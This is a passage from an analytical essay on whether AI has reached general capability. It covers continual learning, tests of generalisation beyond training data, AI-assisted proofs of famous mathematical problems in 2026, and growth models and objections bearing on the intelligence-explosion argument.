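The mathematical results of 2026 make this gap harder to locate. ARC Prize's review of the year cites OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Mathematicians had stated both problems long before, so the proofs show that AI can find new ways to solve problems people have chosen, but they show less about whether it can identify problems worth solving. METR's finding that models could not design useful new evaluations is more direct evidence of a gap, because that task required judgment about which questions to ask.

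Most people, though, would fail a test of general capability that required invention on this scale. Most adults would pass a test of everyday invention, such as improvising a meal or a workaround, but current models would pass it too.

### Learning that lasts

Astra loses most of what it learns in a game when the game ends, because its weights don't change and, in the standard harness, its notes last only for that game. "Continual learning" is the ability to keep acquiring skills after deployment and retain them. Many people who doubt that AGI has arrived regard it as the capability that is still missing.

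Retraining a model on each day's work could let it keep learning, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Current agents mostly avoid this by storing what they learn outside the model. Seth Karten's *Continual Harness*, for example, lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt as it plays a game, without resetting. Starting with no stored knowledge or purpose-built tools, the system got through the early and middle stages of Pokémon Red and Emerald.

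ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player carries lessons from one level to the next, but its designers made the games as different as they could, so there is little to carry from one game to another. The benchmark therefore can't show whether such methods are enough. A better test would put an agent in a job for six months, without anyone organizing its notes, and check whether it handled the thousandth case better than the first.

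Lasting learning is the strongest of these candidates because nearly every adult can do it and most jobs depend on it. But it does not cleanly separate narrow from general capability. Henry Molaison lost most of this ability after surgery, and it would be strange to say that his intelligence had become narrow.

There is also no good reason to require that learning take place in the weights. Notes work well for facts and procedures, but less well for skills that people can't put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. An agent that relied on notes would have learned the job if it became as good as she is after the same number of patients. But if it kept missing what she notices, however many notes it took, the sceptics would have found a real difference between keeping notes and learning in the weights.

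## Whether ability extends beyond the training data

Sceptics argue that a language model seems able to pick up almost any task because it has already seen something very similar. To interpolate is to estimate a value between known ones. Someone who knows the temperature at one o'clock and at three can make a good guess for two o'clock, but can't use those readings to predict next month's weather. According to the interpolation objection, a model answers questions in much the same way, and its training data are so extensive that nearly every question a tester thinks of lies between examples it has seen. It would then do well on any list of varied tasks without having general capability.

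Stated that loosely, the objection can fit any result, because every task resembles something. A testable version predicts that if two tasks are equally hard for anyone who knows the method, an interpolating system should do worse on the one further from the training distribution. Some sceptics think models only reproduce answers they have seen, with small changes. Others grant that models can combine known methods in new ways but doubt that they can come up with a new method. Evidence can refute the first claim without refuting the second.

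Ordinary benchmarks can't reliably show whether a model's ability extends beyond its training data, because that data may contain the test questions or close variants of them. This problem is called contamination, and researchers have three main ways to avoid it.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wording or numbers of known problems | Whether a good score depended on familiar details | Whether the ability extends to unfamiliar kinds of problem |
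| Train a small model on invented data and test it on something different | Exactly which changes defeat that model | Whether a large model with far more varied training would also fail |
| Set problems that nobody has solved | Whether a model can find answers that were not in its data | How far those answers are from published ideas |

### Changing familiar problems

Suppose a model can work out how many apples are left when someone with 12 gives away 5. A tester might change the apples to bolts and the numbers to 431 and 178. If accuracy falls across many problems changed this way, the model may have scored higher on the originals because they were familiar. But subtracting 178 from 431 is also harder than subtracting 5 from 12, so a good test has to make problems less familiar without making them more difficult.

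*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In the best-known version, rot-13, the shift is 13 places, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". The rule is the same for every message, so a person applying it carefully would decode an odd sentence as accurately as an ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. Some of its wrong answers were famous sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do." The researchers also altered sentences slightly, so that one answer contained "our way of thanking", which is one letter different from the much likelier "our way of thinking".

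The interpolation objection predicts this result, but the result depended partly on the prompt. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts. When the model had to answer immediately, it scored zero on most of them. When the prompt showed it how to work through the message letter by letter, its average accuracy rose to 32% with no change to its weights, so the zero scores had understated what it could do.

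Both results are now out of date. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues, who had devised the original test, repeated it with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better than GPT-4, but it still did better on probable answers than on improbable ones. A current agent with a programming tool can avoid decoding by hand, because a few lines of code will shift the letters of any message, however improbable.

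Both sides of the argument can cite that workaround. A sceptic can point out that programs for shifting letters are a common beginner's exercise, so the agent has replaced an unfamiliar task with one from its training data. A defender can reply that skilled people do the same when they recognise a new problem as a version of an old one. Solving the cipher doesn't settle the disagreement, because it requires only a known method.

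### Training on invented data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so some researchers build a small model and choose all of its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and a few operations on them. One operation shifts each letter along the alphabet, and another moves the letters around in the string. For example, a 13-place shift turns COLD into PBYQ, and moving the last letter to the front then gives QPBY. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving the answer.

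The researchers then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question. The models were right every time on the combinations of operations used in training, but almost never on new combinations, even when they had been trained on each operation separately. The researchers concluded that this kind of reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The experiment shows that a model can write out orderly steps without having learned a general rule, so a plausible explanation from a chatbot is weak evidence that it understands the method. The experiment is less informative about large models. If a network is trained on only a handful of combinations, little in its training would lead it to learn that operations can be combined freely, but a network trained on millions of programs and proofs might learn this. Researchers dispute whether broader training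 teaches general methods or only leaves fewer cases uncovered, and an experiment with such narrow training data can't settle the question. People outside the companies can't repeat the test on the companies' models, because it requires knowing everything in the training data.

### Contamination without copied answers

The official ARC-AGI test questions are withheld to prevent contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a year of results on the first two versions of the puzzles and concluded that this protection was no longer enough. The testing software sends a model each puzzle's coloured grids as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or explaining that the digits represent colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

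The model can't have copied the withheld answers, but it had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think the public and withheld puzzles are so alike that practice on one set helps with the other. They could not tell whether Google had trained on such material deliberately or measure how much it helped. The colour code proves that the model was familiar with the puzzles, but not that it solved them only because of that familiarity.

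More broadly, they found that AI reasoning in 2025 depended on "knowledge coverage". Models were reliable in fields that their pretraining data covered well and where a program could check the answer, such as competition mathematics and programming. The researchers argue that people can reason about things they know little about. This is a useful description of where models succeeded, but it doesn't show whether coverage or checkable answers mattered more, because the two usually came together.

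One entry in the competition, CompressARC, was a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It learned only from the puzzle it was solving, and it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. So solving unfamiliar puzzles does not require training on many similar ones, although the systems that had done so scored far higher. The later results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are much less alike, are harder to explain by training on similar examples.

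In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Developments in mathematics gave reason to question that judgment within the year.

### Navier–Stokes and the origin of a method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. No copy of that proof existed beforehand, so the model could not have been reproducing a known answer.

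The agents produced the mathematics, but people decided where to direct the effort and which ideas to spread. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave separate groups of agents different official versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. Staff also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other famous problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

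The version of the Navier-Stokes problem with an outside force qualifies for the million-dollar Millennium Prize under the official rules, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as less interesting and probably much easier than the unforced version. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the rule that lets it qualify a "controversial loophole".

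Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the main approach to the forced version. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that they start with a known flow and repeatedly add small, localised ripples. The slower motion amplifies each ripple until it dominates, and then they add a finer one. The ripples barely affect the slower motion. For equations similar to Euler's, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work only with a force that was not completely smooth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to extend the approach to smooth forces for several equations, including Euler's. They released their results just before OpenAI's announcement.

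Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and taken up their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the result. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, quotes Bubeck as saying that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem independently and in a completely different way, but adds that its Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI maintains that the proofs "differ significantly". It acknowledges that a rumour, which it later connected to Alpöge and Buckmaster, prompted its effort. It also cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

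The dispute matters more for deciding credit than for judging novelty. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its agents may have started from a published method, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed their approach in earlier work and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the agents still had to get from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes, a step that he and Alpöge had not announced. On either account, the system went beyond anything in print, but there is no good evidence that it invented its approach from scratch.

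In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of the unforced version with a Lean formalisation, again relying heavily on AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. A computer first constructs an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the pair had not yet released the numerical part. Specialists had not managed to complete this route, but the cautious sceptic can accept this result too, since the plan already existed.

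### Yang–Mills and missing credits

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, but for decades nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's AI-generated proof of October 2026 did so. (The corresponding Millennium Problem also asks for a proof about the theory's lightest particles, which this one does not supply.)

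OpenAI sent the work to a committee of physicists before releasing it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

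The missing credits matter because readers use references to tell which parts of a proof are new, and a proof that omits them looks more original than it is. A proof checker can't detect whether someone else published a step earlier, because it only checks that each step follows from the ones before it. The committee has not said that everything important in the proof came from earlier work, so the criticism lowers the estimate of the proof's novelty by an unknown amount.

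### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran it through a second, independently written checker, with no errors.

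This result is the hardest to reconcile with cautious scepticism, because mathematicians had said in advance what a proof would need. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. If Tao was right, whoever found the proof did more than carry out a known plan.

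*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which gives some idea of what he and Claude each contributed. The argument builds on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero many times over at each solution. The function's total number of zeros is limited, and each solution accounts for many of them, so there cannot be many solutions. Counting a zero "many times over" relies on something like taking derivatives, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

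Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, then looked for the corresponding situation in the real problem. He and Claude considered chains of "theta lifts", a standard way to turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as one repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

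If that account is accurate, the human chose the problem and the general direction, and the model supplied at least one idea that an expert found startling. Alpöge works for Anthropic and has good reason to praise Claude, but he also gave away some of the credit for his most famous proof, which people rarely do without cause. Some of the ingredients were also new. The timeline of the work begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI, which was probably too recent to have been in Claude's pretraining data.

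The proof also draws heavily on existing mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere, because it is so long and so rough. A new connection between known areas would still count as novel by Tao's standard, and by the standard mathematicians apply to one another. Most great human proofs also make such connections, so a sceptic who calls this interpolation has to call those proofs interpolation too.

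### What the checker contributes

In all these cases, people chose the problem and a program could check whether a formal proof was valid. The checking changes what the results show about the model, because a system with a reliable checker can make an enormous number of bad guesses and lose only computing time. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted in September. In October, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each manuscript dealt with one problem, more than four in five attempts produced nothing that OpenAI chose to release.

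A search like this can get far beyond the training data even if no single step does. Suppose a model can only make small variations on arguments it has seen, and a checker throws out the variations that fail. After a thousand surviving steps, each building on the last, the result may resemble nothing in the data. So even if the interpolation objection is true of the model's individual guesses, it may be false of the system that combines the model with a checker.

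The ability would then depend on having a way to check the answers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because nobody can hold the same wedding thousands of times to find out which plan works best.

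Even in mathematics, where the checker could verify OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem, people had to notice that the theorem was too weak. For many valuable tasks, such as designing a good school, working out what would count as success is a large part of the job.

### Uneven ability and secret data

The autumn's successes came with failures in the same work. Tao describes the unforced Navier–Stokes paper as "technically human-readable" and says it needs more work before it is properly written. One might expect a model that can help produce such a difficult proof to explain it clearly, since its training data include a huge number of well-written papers.

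Claude also misjudged its own field. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which it put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". This confidence had no basis, and Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof had already appeared. The example doesn't show that Claude predicts worse than people, because human forecasters did badly too. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was still 2035, and Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

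If the interpolation objection is right, models should be strong where their training data are plentiful and weak elsewhere. Some current failures fit this poorly. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which can't be due to a shortage of philosophy in the training data. A better explanation may be that developers can automatically reward a model for a valid proof but can't automatically determine which of two philosophical arguments is better. If so, the gap depends more on the kind of feedback a model received than on how far the task is from its training data.

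Testing that explanation properly would require measuring how far a task is from the training data. Outsiders can't do this because the leading companies keep their data secret, so researchers have to rely on substitutes. In the cipher experiments, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* estimated how common a word was from the probability that GPT-2, an old public model, gave it. This works reasonably well for single words, but there is no equivalent way to estimate how common a proof strategy is.

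Publishing the training data would help, though researchers would still have to decide what counts as "near" it. An arithmetic problem about apples, translated into Portuguese, shares hardly any words with the original but needs the same method. Two proofs can share most of their vocabulary but differ in the key idea. A search for matching text would understate the similarity of the first pair and overstate that of the second.

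Models also learn from more than pretraining text. Developers add exercises written by contractors or other models, and sometimes material from users. An agent with web access can also look up a method that isn't stored in its weights. Even OpenAI, which has the records, could not rule out that Buckmaster's and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models. Some developers publish all their training data, but their models are too weak to prove theorems like these.

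## What the singularity argument requires of generality and autonomy

The argument for a singularity starts from recursive self-improvement, so whether AI can go beyond what people already know matters most in AI research. The versions of the argument that philosophers and economists defend require less generality and much less autonomy than the popular versions, which begin with machines that act for themselves and can do everything.

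### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good stated the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He considered it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

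Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that progress would be much faster once a greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that this progress would include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the reasoning into premises that a critic can deny one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues roughly as follows:

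1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Every step holds only in the absence of "defeaters" such as disasters, deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation to build the next system.

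The second premise assumes that developers will make human-level AI by a method they can improve. Machine learning is such a method, but copying a human brain in software might not be, since a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning and on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above their starting level.

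The singularity argument invokes general capability through the word "intelligent", which appears in all three premises. If intelligence is not a single quantity, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold, the meaning of the premises is unclear. Chalmers anticipated this problem and gave a second version of the argument that avoids the word. This version requires some capacity, such as programming ability, that people can give a machine to a greater degree than they have it themselves, and that lets each machine build a successor with proportionately more of it. It also requires a link between that capacity and others we care about.

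In this version, generality matters both to whether the machine can do everything that building a better AI involves and to whether progress in AI research would carry over to other fields. Chalmers finds this carryover more plausible for science than for happiness. An explosion could in principle produce machines that are superb at programming but of little use for making peace.

The premises require autonomy only in a limited sense. The third requires operational independence, because the machine has to do the designing, but none of them specifies where its goals come from. The argument would work equally well whether a company typed "build a better version of yourself" or the machine thought of it. The machine's own goals appear only among the defeaters, since a very intelligent system might decide that creating a successor was not in its interests, which could stop the explosion.

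Vinge thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. But he presented this independence as a consequence of the intelligence explosion, so showing that today's agents get all their goals from people does not refute any step leading to the explosion.

### A simple growth model

Economists have restated the proportionality thesis in a form that allows calculation. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do when running it. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the supply of research labour, with two opposite effects on how long the next doubling takes.

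More labour speeds up progress, though usually less than in proportion, because researchers duplicate one another's work. But the easiest improvements are now gone, so the next ones take more effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses λ for the strength of the first effect and β for the second. If d = λ − β, and with time in suitable units, the model reduces to

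dA/dt = A^(1+d)

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so d is 0.2. When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.7, or 1.62, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the two values are swapped, d is −0.2, and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before.

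If the first doubling takes a year, small differences in d soon add up:

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0 | d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Long run | Infinite after 7.7 years | Steady exponential growth | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

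Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true at some point in the first column. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a well-known 1960 model that used the same kind of mathematics. It fitted past population growth and implied an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A positive d today would therefore be evidence of acceleration for as long as d stayed positive, but we can't use the model to predict how long that would be.

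The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the table assumes that the pace starts at one doubling a year. Full automation might also bring a sudden jump in the number of researchers, which would make the starting pace faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands of people. If the research workforce grew a thousandfold overnight and λ were 0.5, progress would at first be about 32 times as fast. Even with d at −0.2, software would improve a thousandfold in roughly eight months, if nothing else held it back. The sign of d would determine whether the burst sustained itself, but people might not notice the difference for some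 time.

### The work that a narrow system cannot do

The model assumed that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the rest of the work limits the gain. When a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the remainder goes at its old speed, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Consider a project that takes people 100 hours, of which AI can do 90. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 hours.

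| Share of the work AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, making it able to do more of the work helps far more than making it faster. If a system writes excellent code but cannot tell which experiments are worth running, its developers still have to wait for people to choose them. Narrowness outside AI research might not matter. For example, a machine could fail Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and still be able to redesign a training algorithm. The singularity argument therefore depends on breadth across the tasks of AI research, which is much less than most definitions of AGI require.

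The formula is strict because it treats every task as indispensable and in fixed proportion to the others. Laboratories can often make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. For example, a laboratory that lacks the judgment to pick the best of twenty ideas can try all twenty if it has enough automated labour. Tadepalli represents the ease of such substitution with a number σ, which is zero when none is possible. If nine-tenths of tasks are automated and σ is zero, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most tenfold, as in the formula. If σ is 0.61, his baseline value, the limit is about 370-fold. How much a machine's narrowness matters therefore depends heavily on σ, which researchers have borrowed from models of the wider economy and hardly measured in AI laboratories.

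The share f can also rise. Earlier models described the period after AI had automated all of AI research, but Tadepalli shows that an explosion does not require full automation. The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough to keep raising the limit. AI must also get more efficient at the tasks it already does, because learning new tasks does not by itself add automated researchers. A company with enough computing power for a thousand automated researchers still has a thousand after they learn more tasks, and has to divide them among more tasks.

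### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI technology as a whole can improve itself without any single system doing so. He thinks the common picture of the singularity, in which one machine rewrites itself, is mistaken. He instead describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including the tasks of AI research. One service might propose changes to a training method while others write the code, run the tests and look for errors. The improved methods then go into the next generation of services.

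Drexler's example of a finished product is a translation system. It might know a great deal of history, psychology and engineering, because translating well requires it, and it might translate better than any person. But it would have no need to do an AI developer's work as well. Developers can do the learning centrally, as the makers of self-driving cars do when they pool the experience of a whole fleet, and then test a stable product before releasing it. For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services on demand, and it belongs to the whole collection of services. Someone claiming that AGI has arrived cannot combine results from different models, but someone making the growth argument can, because that argument depends on whether the work gets done.

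The process would still need several things from people:

- **Purposes.** Someone has to say what a new service is for and whether the result is what they wanted. Drexler expects this to take strong human guidance.
- **Resources.** Basic research uses the computing power allocated to it, and people decide how much that is.
- **Missing insights.** People supply whatever ideas the services cannot yet produce. Drexler expects this contribution to shrink.
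- **Strategic decisions.** The stakes are high and speed matters less, so he sees little pressure to hand these decisions over.

Drexler argues that none of this need slow basic research much, since people can guide and monitor it from outside the central loop. That depends on what the monitoring involves. Suppose each round of improvement takes 30 days of technical work and two days of human review. If AI cuts the technical work to an hour, the round still takes just over two days, and however fast the technical work becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 16. Starting the next round before the review is finished removes that limit, but reviewers may then find a fault several rounds late. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise needed to find such faults. Drexler is right that human direction and rapid improvement can coexist, but people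 are likely to do less of the directing as improvement gets faster.

Chalmers expected AI without goals of its own to be at best a temporary stage. He thought that any intelligence explosion involving such limited systems would be limited too, and that someone would eventually build autonomous ones. Drexler's view is compatible with the prediction about autonomous systems, since he also expects people to want agents that plan and act. The claim that the explosion would be limited is doubtful if "limited" only means that people set the systems' goals, because the growth model doesn't depend on who sets them.

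Developments since 2019 have supported half of Drexler's account. As he argued, improvement takes place in a research organisation, with its staff, code and many copies of its models, and a model's weights stay fixed while it works. But the systems doing the work are mostly general-purpose models given different instructions, like the one that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, rather than the specialised services he described. His main point still holds, because it concerns who or what is improving, and one general model following instructions in a thousand roles need not have an agenda.

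The word "singularity" sometimes refers to a scenario without an explosion. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* warns of an "automation singularity", in which companies and governments hand over so much to automated systems that people end up subject to uncaring machines. This would not require AGI or accelerating research, so the growth model neither supports nor undermines it.

### Harder ideas

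Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that an explosion carrying AI several orders of magnitude beyond people is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders owe correspondingly strong evidence. This is fair, but a smaller claim needs less evidence. Chan and colleagues count it as an explosion if years of progress happen in months. That could happen and then end long before it produced the machine Thorstad has in mind.

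Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years only by greatly increasing its research spending. Thorstad emphasises that the difficulty lies in the remaining problems themselves, so having machines do the research will not remove it.

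The growth model already includes this effect as β, and defenders of the explosion accept it. They reply that in their case each discovery adds more researchers. The chip figures illustrate this reply. Over 43 years, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistors. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. However, advances in chips did not add researchers in this way, and the figures for AI software are much less favourable.

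Researchers express those figures as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when d is positive. Tadepalli sets his own estimate beside those of Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
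|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency, mainly of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, so on this evidence d is more likely positive than negative, but all but one of the ranges include negative values. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

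Tadepalli's figure is close to the line between the two outcomes. He estimates that AI efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07. A slightly lower estimate of efficiency growth would reverse the conclusion, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, which vary all the uncertain inputs, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

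Estimates of this kind may also overstate how much researchers contributed to progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that thinking is the only source of progress in the model behind the chess estimate, although large experiments probably contribute too. Laboratories gained computers as well as staff over the period studied. If the added computers caused some of the progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less than the historical figures imply, and the true r would be lower than estimated.

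### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's second main objection is that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and he supports it with the tenfold limit calculated above. Vinge described a similar failure in 1993. He wrote that if no singularity came, the reason might be that people could not automate the complex design work that better hardware required.

Tadepalli replies that the bottleneck seems to be shrinking fast enough for an explosion. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and takes that length from METR's time horizons. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting measure, which must exceed 1 for an explosion, is 3.45, but its range of 0.6 to 8.2 includes values below 1.

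The singularity argument's weak point is its assumption about task length. METR measures its time horizon mostly on tasks that a program can score, and models that could do a week's work of that kind could not design a useful new evaluation. If the remaining human tasks are hard because they require judgment, longer horizons may not make them automatable. The share of automated work would then level off below 100%, and human work would remain a bottleneck. Evidence that models' abilities are narrow within AI research would therefore weaken the singularity argument more than any verdict on whether today's models are AGI.

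Thorstad's next objection concerns physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates heat that is hard to remove, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that physics limits intelligence, but thought human intelligence was unlikely to be anywhere near that limit. A limit far above human intelligence would leave room for an intelligence explosion before stopping it.

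Recent defenders also avoid much of this objection by arguing for an explosion in software alone, on existing computers. However, researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automated researchers would compete for the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model it can do so quite easily, but it hardly can in the second, which allows for experiments growing along with the leading AI models. Millions of automated researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed, since a small experiment may reveal little about what works in a very large model, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

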